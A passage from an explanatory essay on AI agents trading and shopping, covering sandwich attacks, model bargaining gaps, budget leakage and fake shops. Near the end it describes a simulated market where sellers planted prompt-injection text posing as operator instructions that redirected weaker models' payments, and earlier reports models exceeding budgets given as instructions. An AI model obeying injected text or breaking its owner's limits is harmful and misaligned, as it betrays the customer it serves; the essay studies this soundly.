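In the earlier pool with 1,000,000 USDC, a trader who first bought ETH with 50,000 USDC would reduce the quote for the 10,000 USDC order from 4.95 ETH to 4.49. A 1% tolerance would not prevent that loss, because it is measured from the reduced quote. ETH trades in many places, so arbitrageurs would quickly correct the price, and a careful wallet could compare it with prices elsewhere, but a new token with a single pool has no outside price to check.

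Later, in April and May 2026, two bots that were probably run by one operator attacked traders on Base 1,448 times and earned $941 before fees. Eight of the wallets they attacked traded in the same pool every five or six blocks. All 284 orders from those wallets had a minimum payout of zero, which meant they had no limit.

Prediction may not explain all of these attacks. For 31 irregular orders from 22 senders, the bots also offered a fee exactly one unit above the sender's on the purchase and equal to it on the sale. That would be hard to do from a schedule, so the operator may have had some access to pending orders.

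### The sandwich bot that took the bait

On June 20, 2026, an attacker took about $7.5 million from jaredfromsubway.eth, the bot behind most of Ethereum's sandwich attacks. Blockaid's *The Predator Becomes the Prey* describes how the attacker used the bot's trading rules against it.

To trade through a program on Ethereum, an account usually has to give the program permission to move some of its tokens. The permission stays open until the program uses it or the account withdraws it. The attacker created dozens of tokens that imitated well-known ones, and pools where trading them looked profitable. The bot took the trades and gave the permissions they required.

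The early trades were profitable. In one, the bot put in about 0.602 ETH and got back 0.603. Later trades were also profitable but left the permissions open. According to CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis*, the bot treated each permission as used up by its trade, without checking. The attacker then used the open permissions to take the bot's real tokens in a single transaction. Based on CertiK's block numbers, this happened about 21 hours after the bot's first bait trade.

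An account using the bot's name, probably run by an impersonator, claimed a loss of $15 million, according to The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026). No security firm traced a loss much above $7.5 million.

A month earlier, the bot had committed more than $1.14 million to front-running a swap of a few dollars by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. As shown earlier, even a tiny order can allow a large front-run. This case also shows how easily a stranger could get the bot to move a large sum.

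Unlike a fixed order, the bot could choose its trades, their sizes and the programs it dealt with, but it judged opportunities by a fixed rule that an outsider could learn by watching. This freedom also meant it could lose more. The bot could give a stranger permission to take its holdings, whereas a 10,000 USDC order with a price limit can't expose the rest of the trader's money. An AI shopping assistant with a payment card might make a similar mistake if a seller misled it.

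Blockaid recommends lists of approved tokens and limits on permissions, and sells a service that enforces such rules. These precautions are sensible for most automated traders, but a bot like this one would lose some business, since it made money by trading unfamiliar tokens before anyone else did.

### Cheaper opponents

People may keep the same order settings for years, while the software on the other side is getting cheaper to improve. Wen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *EVAGE*, describe a system in which AI agents write and adapt trading bots:

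1. One agent writes the code that finds opportunities in past blockchain data.
2. A second writes the code that chooses the trades and their sizes.
3. A third tests the bot on a copy of the blockchain.
4. A coordinating agent sends any errors back to whichever agent can fix them, until the bot makes at least one profitable trade on past data.

The agents do all this in advance, because a language model would be too slow to make decisions during live trading. They reproduced six strategies from research papers, with human experts reviewing the code, and produced five new variants. They also adapted strategies to other kinds of pools and to two other blockchains. Model costs came to less than $60.

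Wen and colleagues tested the bots on more than 1.5 million past blocks from each of Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, the variants earned between 1.02 and 15.97 times as much as the strategies they were based on. These are totals across three kinds of pools, and in constant-product pools one variant earned less than the original (496 ETH against 761). The five variants were only modestly new, since each combined an existing strategy with an existing method for choosing trade sizes.

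The bots never traded in a live market. The tests assumed unlimited capital and no competitors, and left out payments to block builders. Wen and colleagues therefore call the revenues upper bounds.

Some of the gains also seem to come from how the tests valued tokens. In the main example, a trader sells 615 ETH, and a bot then buys ETH from one of the affected pools. The original strategy makes 9.80 ETH and the new variant makes 71.32. These profits assume a daily rate of about 2,876 USDC per ETH, but the pool data imply that ETH cost about 2,596 USDC just before the sale. At that price, the original would make about 0.9 ETH and the variant would lose about 0.2. The exchange rate should matter less for sandwiches, which begin and end with the same token.

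Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, provides better evidence that searchers use AI in practice, by comparing outages at AI companies with the activity of 8,516 Ethereum addresses. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell by about a third, then rebounded on the third day. Releases of non-trading programs didn't change, and existing bots kept trading as usual. This fits the idea that searchers use AI to write bots but not to run them.

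The number of addresses doing arbitrage quadrupled between late 2024 and late 2026, while the number making sandwich attacks fell. Wu suggests that arbitrage needs only code and public data, but sandwich attacks also need early access to orders and a way to place trades around them. The top 50 addresses still made two-thirds of all trades in the study.

Cheaper code therefore doesn't necessarily lead to more sandwich attacks. It may do more to increase attacks by prediction, which can work from public records alone. Searchers with better software still can't take more from a fixed order than its price limit allows, but the software can make it worthwhile for them to study small pools and individual traders they used to ignore.

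### The $50 million claim

BlockEden.xyz's *The $50M Quarterly Tax No One Is Measuring* says that on-chain AI agents lose more than $50 million a quarter because they trade predictably. BlockEden.xyz sells blockchain connections to developers of such agents. The post assumes that agents lose 2% to 4% of what they trade and doesn't measure any agent's losses. It gives neither the trading volume nor a reason for that rate.

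At those rates, a loss of $50 million implies $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of trading per quarter. If agents instead lost about $74 per $100,000 traded, the earlier estimate for public orders on Ethereum, they would lose roughly $1 million to $2 million on the same volume.

According to the post, extraction also rose by more than 40% in certain pools as weekly agent transactions rose from 5,000 to 25,000. Even if that is right, extraction grew much more slowly than agent activity, and the 40% figure may include harmless arbitrage. No data in the post support the $50 million figure. The attacks on Base that Heimbach and colleagues link to predictable behaviour earned less than $1,200 in total, though their method would miss occasional attackers.

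The post's explanation of why agents might be predictable is more useful. Many trade on a schedule or whenever a public price feed updates, and use the same route and slippage tolerance each time. Their owners want this regularity because it makes the agents reliable and easy to check.

### Randomizing time and size

*When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) models an agent that checks prices at fixed intervals and trades a fixed amount whenever the price gap between two blockchains is large enough. An attacker who sees enough of the agent's past trades can learn the rule and predict its next trade. This assumes the agent responds only to public information. An agent that also used private instructions would be harder to predict, even if it followed them mechanically.

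One study suggests adding random variation to the time and size of each trade. In its simulations, a moderate amount of variation cut the trading agent's exposure to attack by more than half, with only a modest loss of profit. The study didn't test this against real attackers.

In their model, the cost of varying the size grows with the square of the variation. Ignoring transaction costs, a typical variation of 20% loses 4% of the benefit of trading, while 50% loses 25%.

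Ye and colleagues argue that an attacker needs to know the size of a trade to choose the size of its own. But as with hidden order sizes, the attacker can plan for the smallest order it expects. If the 10,000 USDC order varied between 8,000 and 12,000, planning for 8,000 would still guarantee the attacker about 81 USDC before costs. Varying the size helps mainly when it makes some orders too small to be worth attacking.

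An attacker can still trade ahead of an order placed at a random time within a known period. If a trader always buys between noon and one o'clock, a bot can buy at noon, wait for the order and then sell. Waiting is risky in a pool for ETH, because arbitrageurs would push the price back down and the bot would lose money. It is much safer in a token's only pool, where nobody can profit by correcting the price. Random timing is therefore least useful for the obscure tokens where predictable traders are most exposed.

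Randomness makes an agent less reliable, and how much this matters depends on the job. Someone who buys ETH every week loses little on average by waiting an extra hour, but an agent chasing a brief price gap may miss it. Randomness also makes an agent harder to supervise, because its owner can't easily tell whether a late trade at a poor price was bad luck, bad judgment or disloyalty. Privately recording each random choice before the trade would help the owner tell which it was.

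## Weak AI assistants against stronger ones

An assistant that bargains in words is harder to predict than a wallet that buys every two minutes, but it can still get a worse price than a better assistant would. The other side may gain an advantage by asking for more and conceding more slowly, without needing to read the assistant's instructions or trade ahead of it.

### Anthropic's office market

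The best evidence involving real goods comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees to trade their belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person got an agent with custom instructions and $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on the office chat system without checking back with their owners.

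Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew who had which. People exchanged the goods in only one of the markets, an all-Opus one in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
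|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The price estimates compare the same item across markets. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a difference of a couple of dollars matters. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

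The effect on the number of deals is also large, since the average person took part in only about 5.4 deals in the real market. But upgrading everyone probably wouldn't give everyone two more deals. The real market had 186 deals even though every agent ran on Opus, while the other three markets averaged 199. Some of the extra deals Opus users made in the mixed markets may have been ones Haiku users would otherwise have made. More deals aren't always better, either, since one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

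Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After accounting for this, Anthropic estimates a gain of around $1, which isn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which isn't significant either. People chose their own instructions, so this comparison is weaker than the one between randomly assigned models.

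The setting was unusually friendly. The participants were volunteers trading cheap second-hand goods with colleagues, using their employer's money. One asked to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", an instruction a merchant is unlikely to give its sales agent. Anthropic cautions that the price gaps may be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The company has an interest in showing that its more capable model is worth having, but it also published the null results.

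### Older models and larger purchases

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could suit both sides, so a sensible buyer would walk away.

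To measure the cost of using a weaker agent, researchers started with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, then replaced one side with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Paid about 2% more | Received 14% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Paid about 2% more | Received 8% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Paid about 1% more | Received 7% less |

The weak sellers received 9.5% less on average. That is a percentage of the price, so a seller with a 20% profit margin would lose nearly half of the profit. The figures come from only 39 negotiations that every pairing completed, and expensive houses dominate the totals.

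The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's across the whole experiment. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points, while changing the buyer's model with GPT-3.5 as the seller moved it by only 2.6. One likely reason is that the talks started from a retail price, which the seller could refuse to lower. Among six versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger versions generally got better deals, whether buying or selling.

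Some buyers also went over budget, including Qwen2.5-7B in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. A liquidity pool would have canceled these purchases, but here the limit was only an instruction to the model. Better negotiators didn't always follow it more reliably. o3, the strongest negotiator overall, went over budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Zhu and colleagues think a generous budget makes an agent settle early, and some agents also revealed their budgets. But part of the pattern may be automatic, because a buyer with a small budget can stay within it only by getting a large discount.

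All nine models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current assistant would lose. The experiment's design is still useful, and newer studies have largely followed it.

### Tournaments in 2026

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations in which five models played both buyer and seller against one another and themselves. They measured how much each side won of the bargaining range, which is the gap between the lowest price the seller will accept and the highest the buyer will pay.

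Suppose a buyer would pay up to $1,200 for a laptop and the seller would accept $900. The best buyer, o3, won 47.2% of the range between those limits on average, which would mean paying about $1,058. The worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash, won 24.3% and would have paid about $1,127. In individual pairings, the buyer's share ranged from 61.8% to 11.6%, equivalent to laptop prices from about $1,015 to $1,165.

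The difference seems to come from ordinary bargaining. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others, and then made large concessions to close the deal. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining room to negotiate in each round, compared with 47% for o3. Despite these larger concessions, it closed only 86.4% of the deals that could have suited both sides, the lowest rate of any buyer, while o3 closed 98%.

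Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested newer models on wholesale contracts, where a buyer and seller agree on a quantity and a payment. Their most useful comparison pairs GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the combined profit.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

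The stronger model did better in both roles. It made an average profit of $931 when selling to the weaker model, which made $680 when selling to the stronger one. But upgrading the buyer added 10.4 percentage points against the weak seller and only 2.7 against the strong one. If shopping works the same way, a better assistant helps a customer least when the merchant's software is good. Project Deal doesn't show this asymmetry, since Opus was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers.

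When the buyer and seller used models from different companies, a model's overall capability poorly predicted its share of the profit. Against the other flagships, Google's Gemini 3 Pro won 66.7% of the profit as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, won only 27.3% as a seller. Liang and Xu present this as a qualification of Project Deal, which tested models from only one company.

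They also told both agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink with every extra round. Changing these rates moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points in the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini pairings, compared with about 17 for swapping the models' roles. This is consistent with the null result for aggressive instructions, because telling an agent to "negotiate hard" changes its manner, whereas these rates changed what both agents believed was at stake.

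Two other benchmarks tested more recent models against simulated opponents. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated businesses and bargained with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 won 81.1% of the bargaining range and Kimi K2.6 won 59.6%. A typical model's share varied by about nine percentage points between kinds of supplier, so the choice of model made more difference than the kind of supplier.

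*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had 11 models compete for customers as merchants. GPT-5.4 made $266 at its default setting and $1,936 when set to reason longer. People with the same assistant could therefore get different results depending on how much computation they pay for. In Liang and Xu's tests, more reasoning made GPT-5.2 faster but didn't change how the profit was divided. But both sides in those tests used the same setting, so neither had an advantage.

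### Training an agent to bargain

A small model trained to negotiate can beat a much more capable one. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer by rewarding it for the share of the bargaining range it won. The buyer scored zero when talks failed and received a penalty for going over budget.

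The untrained buyer scored 0.01. With a $56 budget for a beauty product listed at $70, it opened at $50 and soon offered the full $56. After training, it opened at $10 and paid $30. Its average score rose to 0.77, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored 0.40 against the same seller. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer scored 0.41 and a GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.18.

Bargaining this hard loses some deals. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer closed 75% of its deals, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. Someone who urgently needs a replacement part might reasonably prefer the GPT-5.4 buyer, even though it is the weaker bargainer.

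Sellers can use the same method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, trained an agent to negotiate with several buyers at once over a range of similar products. Its messages were limited, so it had to work out which buyers would pay most for which products. The agent matched or beat models with around a trillion parameters. A large merchant makes enough sales to justify this kind of training, but a single shopper buys too little. The company that makes the shopper's assistant might be able to justify it, but only if it wanted the assistant to haggle.

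The strongest bargainers may be purpose-built programs that don't use language. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) compared nine language models with two such programs in a simulated freight market where agents could only name a price, accept or walk away. One program chose the price with the best expected result, and the other had learned to imitate a stronger strategy. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none.

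The models were old or small, and one nearly always ran out of time on the researchers' single-GPU workstation. Llama 3.3 70B did much better than the other models and had the highest average profit of any agent buying freight, although its lead wasn't statistically significant. Still, the result is a reason not to equate expressiveness with strength.

### Whether the gaps will shrink

Outright blunders are becoming less common. In Liang and Xu's tests, one side accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations between each company's weakest models, 0.6% of those between mid-level models and none of those between flagships. Most of the failures came from two older models that don't reason before answering. As cheap assistants improve, they should at least stay within a budget and avoid deals worse than no deal.

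Dividing the bargaining range is different because one side's gain is the other's loss. If both assistants improve equally, the laptop's price stays about the same. A weak assistant catches up only if it improves faster than its opponent.

Some evidence suggests that added software can narrow the gap between weak and strong models. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on exercises from business school negotiation courses. They then added software that helped each model keep track of the other side's preferences and plan its next move. The software helped weak models a lot and the strongest ones only a little. In exercises covering several issues at once, ERNIE-4.5 rose from 12th place to 7th. When the only issue was price, GPT-5 still led, but by a smaller margin.

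Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM Rationalis?* that negotiating ability doesn't improve with better models. They had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house, with a seller who would accept as little as $225,000 and a buyer who would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. Two of the models settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the two limits, and none matched the human result.

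But each model bargained with a copy of itself. A price of $225,000 is terrible for one copy and perfect for the other, so it can't show which model would win against a different opponent. The study also included no frontier models. The later tournaments are better evidence, and they showed clear differences between models.

Gaps between stronger and weaker assistants have appeared in several generations of models, from GPT-3.5 against DeepSeek-R1 to Claude Opus 4.7 against Kimi K2.6. They will therefore probably persist in some form, because relative skill decides who gets the better price. Nobody appears to have rerun the same market over several years with each year's best and cheapest models, so we can't tell whether the gaps are getting smaller.

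Even a large gap between assistants costs the weaker side little when the bargaining range is narrow. The office market was full of one-off items with no obvious price. A person buying a standard laptop that ten shops sell for about $1,000 has less to lose, if the assistant checks the other shops.

### Losing without being attacked

A sandwich attacker worsens the price of a trade that would have gone ahead without it. A strong bargaining agent is usually the other party to the trade, and there was no earlier price for it to worsen. The buyer who pays $1,127 for a laptop they value at $1,200 is $73 better off than with no laptop. Their $69 loss is relative to the price o3 might have got them.

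If every loss to a stronger agent counted as exploitation, ordinary haggling would count too. Opening high, waiting and conceding slowly are legitimate tactics for a person, and they seem legitimate for software as well. False claims and hidden instructions are not legitimate, and stronger agents may also be better at those.

Ordinary pressure can still do harm when an assistant can't hold to its limits. Bergemann and colleagues included cases in which the buyer's highest price was below the seller's lowest, so any deal would leave at least one owner worse off than no deal. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. When o3 bargained with a copy of itself, the seller never sold at a loss.

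### Why the user may never find out

Anyone can work out what a sandwiched trader lost, even years later, from the blockchain's public records and the pool's formula.

Bargaining has no such formula. The laptop buyer sees a price of $1,127, which is below the budget and may well be below the list price. They don't know that the seller would have accepted $900. Even if they could read the whole conversation, they couldn't learn from it what price a different assistant would have negotiated.

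In Project Deal, people rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. These averages may be weaker evidence of equal fairness than they seem, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's overpriced purchases and underpriced sales would have canceled out.

Opus users rated their satisfaction only 0.22 points higher than Haiku users did on a seven-point scale, which isn't statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, the true share preferring Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so some people may have noticed a difference. But they were comparing results from all four markets side by side, while an ordinary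 user sees only one.

Anthropic could measure the disadvantage because it assigned the models at random and sold the same items several times. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011), but those figures imply that the difference typically varied by about $9 from item to item. By the usual statistical standards, a seller would need to sell about 50 items twice, once through each model, to have a good chance of detecting the gap. A company that runs an assistant or a marketplace could make such comparisons across thousands of sales, but it may have little reason to tell users that they got the weaker agent.

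## What an AI assistant reveals and what it accepts

The stronger assistants in the last section mostly won by ordinary bargaining. An opponent can do even better if it learns how much the customer would pay or gets the assistant to accept a false claim.

### What a budget is worth to a seller

Take the earlier laptop, which the buyer values at $1,200 and the seller would part with for $900. Suppose the seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows only that buyers' budgets are spread evenly between $900 and $1,300. At a price p, a fraction (1,300 − p)/400 of buyers accept, so the seller's average profit per buyer is

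(p − 900)(1,300 − p)/400.

The seller's average profit is highest at a price of $1,100, where half the buyers accept and the seller makes $100 per buyer. The buyer with a $1,200 budget pays $100 less than they would have been willing to. A seller who knows each budget charges that buyer $1,200 and keeps that $100. The seller's average profit doubles to $200, partly because it can also sell to people with budgets below $1,100. Those people get a laptop they otherwise wouldn't have bought, but they pay everything it is worth to them.

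Sellers can also give away their limits. In a test case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an assistant is selling a used Honda Civic for $15,000, with secret instructions to accept no less than $12,000. The buyer first asks for the lowest price the assistant would accept, and an honest answer could cost the owner $3,000.

A leaked budget helps a seller the way a public slippage tolerance helps a searcher, but it usually lets the seller take more. The 1% tolerance on the 10,000 USDC order let a searcher take about 100 USDC, while the leaked laptop budget raises the price by 9%. The seller may also keep the whole gain, whereas searchers who can see the same order compete for it and bid away most of theirs.

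But a searcher can rely on the pool to execute the order at any price within the limit, while the laptop buyer's assistant can still refuse or check other shops.

Other facts can be as revealing as a budget. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that tells a supplier that the company's stock is low or its deadline is close. The agent needs these facts to buy sensibly, so the company can't withhold them from it. The paper proposes checking each outgoing message and blocking or rewriting any that would reveal too much. This should catch a careless sentence, but a seller can still work out a budget that the buyer never states.

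### Guessing a budget from a description

Most people who ask an assistant to buy headphones say something about themselves. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) tested how much a seller could learn about the buyer from the assistant's shopping.

1. They gave a buyer agent either a description of a customer with no dollar amount, or a budget with strict instructions to keep it secret. Each method covered six spending levels, from $50 to $500.
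2. The buyer talked for up to four turns with a seller agent that had five pairs of headphones, priced from $49.99 to $399.99.
3. A separate agent read the conversation, without the price list, and estimated the most the customer would pay.

They ran 60 conversations at each level for each method, or 720 in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part.

| Intended limit | Customer described | Average estimate from the description | Average estimate from the secret budget |
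|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Graduate student | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | Recent graduate in a first job | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | Young marketing professional | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | Consultant who travels often | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | Music enthusiast | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | Serious audiophile | $510 | $222 |

Each extra dollar in the intended limit raised the estimate by about a dollar when the assistant had a description, but by only 21 cents when it had a secret budget. A shopper who wants privacy may therefore do better to give the assistant a number than a personal description, at least when the seller doesn't press for the number. Alavi and Nozari had told their seller not to ask about budgets unless the buyer raised the subject.

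Some descriptions practically stated the answer, with phrases such as "every dollar matters". The researchers rewrote them without any financial language, and the estimate still rose by 85 cents per dollar. In another test, they kept the original descriptions but deleted every mention of the customer's job, possessions and way of life from the finished conversations, and the estimate rose by 93 cents per dollar. The student's agent weighed a $40 price difference at length, while the audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a $400 price.

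The accuracy depended on product prices that were still in the conversations. When the researchers removed all dollar amounts, the estimates stayed in the right order but became far too high, at $161 for the student and $1,390 for the audiophile. But a real seller knows its own prices, so this dependence does little to protect the customer.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers chose the "correct" answers themselves. A real consultant might refuse to spend more than $80 on headphones. When the researchers wrote two other descriptions meant to suggest a $300 limit, the average estimates were $290 and $480. The experiment shows that an assistant's shopping reflects the description it was given, but it doesn't show that a seller can tell what a particular person would pay.

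Alavi and Nozari's evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that instructions to the assistant can't stop this kind of leak. They only edited the conversations afterward, and never told an agent that had a description of its customer to hide the customer's circumstances.

They also did not measure any effect on price. The seller's prices were fixed apart from a discount of up to 10%, and the seller never received the estimates.

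### Guessing a budget from offers

An assistant that haggles gives the seller more information. In an example from *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), Alice has a secret budget of $3,000 for health insurance. Her agent uses a cryptographic proof that keeps the insurer from learning the number directly, but the insurer can still infer it from the agent's offers.

Suppose the agent offers $2,000, then $2,500, then $2,750. The second increase is half the first. If the pattern continues, the offers approach

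2,000 + 500/(1 − ½) = 3,000.

Real assistants aren't this regular, but in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, some gave up a large share of their remaining room in each round. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage* proposes adding randomness to the offers so that customers with similar budgets produce similar sequences, much as a trader might vary the size of an order. It proves that the offers still converge. This randomness hides small differences between budgets better than large ones.

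Even one offer can reveal how much a buyer is willing to pay. Liu and colleagues note in *Learning to Sell* that language models' opening bids tend to rise with their secret valuations. To keep their seller from learning this pattern, they replaced about half of the buyers' opening bids with random ones at 25% to 30% of the list price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and finally agreed to $480. Its first offer had already shown that it would pay $480, so the seller had no reason to accept less.

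Telling an assistant to keep secrets seems to help only a little in difficult negotiations. *MAGPIE* (2025) measured the share of private information that agents gave away in such negotiations. Explicit secrecy instructions cut that share by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents hinted at more information than they disclosed outright. Without explicit instructions, one OpenAI model partly revealed 48.8% of its private information and fully revealed 11.0%.

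Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on price in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. As in *Learning to Sell*, they trained a seller to bargain with several buyers at once using a limited number of messages. Untrained models tended to focus on the buyer who bid highest at the start. The trained seller learned to probe for buyers with larger hidden budgets, then concentrated on them. It captured substantially more of the available gain than leading general-purpose models.

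The improvement came from both better bargaining and closing deals with high-value buyers, so it doesn't show the separate value of discovering a budget. Liu and colleagues also report that the seller's methods carried over to buyers with unfamiliar styles.

Like sellers, the customer's own assistant might use this information. Money.ca describes research in which shopping agents showed users different sponsored products depending on the socioeconomic status the users disclosed or the agent inferred. A customer could hide everything from the shop and still get worse options if their assistant doesn't act in their interest.

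### Fake deals and fake shops

An assistant that reveals no private information can still lose money by accepting a false claim. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a test of nine models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If every model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

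The gap between Opus and the rest is too large to be due to chance. The 37% figure is less informative because it depends on how the fake deal looked, what else was for sale and which models took part. It isn't an estimate of how often real customers get cheated.

Assistants also make many mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that agents failed nearly half the time when Visa had them carry out tasks such as buying a TV.

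Fake shops have already reached customers through AI recommendations. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, didn't keep a separate website for it. Scammers put up imitations of its old site for shoppers still looking for it. Android Authority reports that, according to the scam-detection service Ask Silver, ChatGPT directed people to such sites and to a copy of the homeware chain Dunelm's site. Customers lost their money and exposed their payment details.

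ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* reports that the cloned retail sites offered discounts of up to 80%. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suspects that someone planted fake pages among the sources ChatGPT uses. That is plausible, but ChatGPT could also have found the sites through an ordinary search.

The security company F-Secure asked ChatGPT about a sweater it had seen in a scam advertisement. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its claims of a "70% off" retirement sale, a price cut from $199 to $59.99 and only six sweaters left. It also mentioned some bad reviews and suggested paying by credit card, but it gave the evidence against the shop too little weight. F-Secure sells protection against scams, so it has an interest in such examples, but a writer for Tom's Guide lost $150 on a swimsuit in much the same way.

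In these cases, a person read the recommendation and placed the order. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, published the day before Black Friday 2026, warns that the risk now extends to agents that pay on their own. None of these reports shows how common such losses are.

An assistant that is sometimes fooled may still be safer than its owner, because people are fooled too. *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026) cites an October survey in which 43% of Americans said AI-generated advertisements had duped them.

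### Dishonest sellers in a simulated market

The most detailed experiment on manipulation is a simulated market from Microsoft, which Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, populated entirely with AI agents. Customers' assistants searched for a restaurant or a building contractor, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid. In some runs, one business used a dishonest description:

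- It claimed awards or certifications it didn't have.
- It invented reviews and customer numbers.
- It frightened customers away from its competitors, for example with talk of food poisoning.
- It included text disguised as instructions from the assistant's operator, telling the assistant to choose that business. Researchers call this prompt injection. A stronger version also claimed there was an emergency at competing businesses.

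Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, and dishonest businesses typically received less than one of three possible payments. But Gemini's average reached 1.6 payments in the restaurant market when the description contained the stronger hidden instructions.

The other models did much worse. Hidden instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. False credentials and fake reviews also worked on the two small models. A person would ignore a restaurant description that ordered them to eat there, but a language model receives both its instructions and the seller's description as text, and a weak model can confuse the two.

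The dishonest descriptions were fixed in advance. A real seller could try thousands of versions on its own copy of a popular assistant and publish whichever worked best, just as a searcher tests a trade before sending it. Sonnet resisted these descriptions, but a determined seller might find one that works.

### Taking the first offer

Assistants that resisted lies still compared offers poorly. Every model in the Microsoft market strongly favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate, took the first offer every time under some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this bias as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond quickly. The advantage was smaller in the least biased result, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

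The customer lost nothing by taking the first offer if the offers were equally good, but the habit is harmful when a better offer arrives later. In a related test of search rankings with identical businesses, the stronger models showed almost no preference for any position in the list.

Another part of the experiment suggests that this happens. The researchers measured a customer's benefit by valuing an order that met all the customer's requirements at twice its average price, then subtracting what the customer paid. When they gave assistants 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw, so they made little use of the extra choice.

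Bansal and colleagues think a long list makes it more likely that the earliest offers come from unsuitable businesses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash struggled to make a good shortlist, but they came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches.

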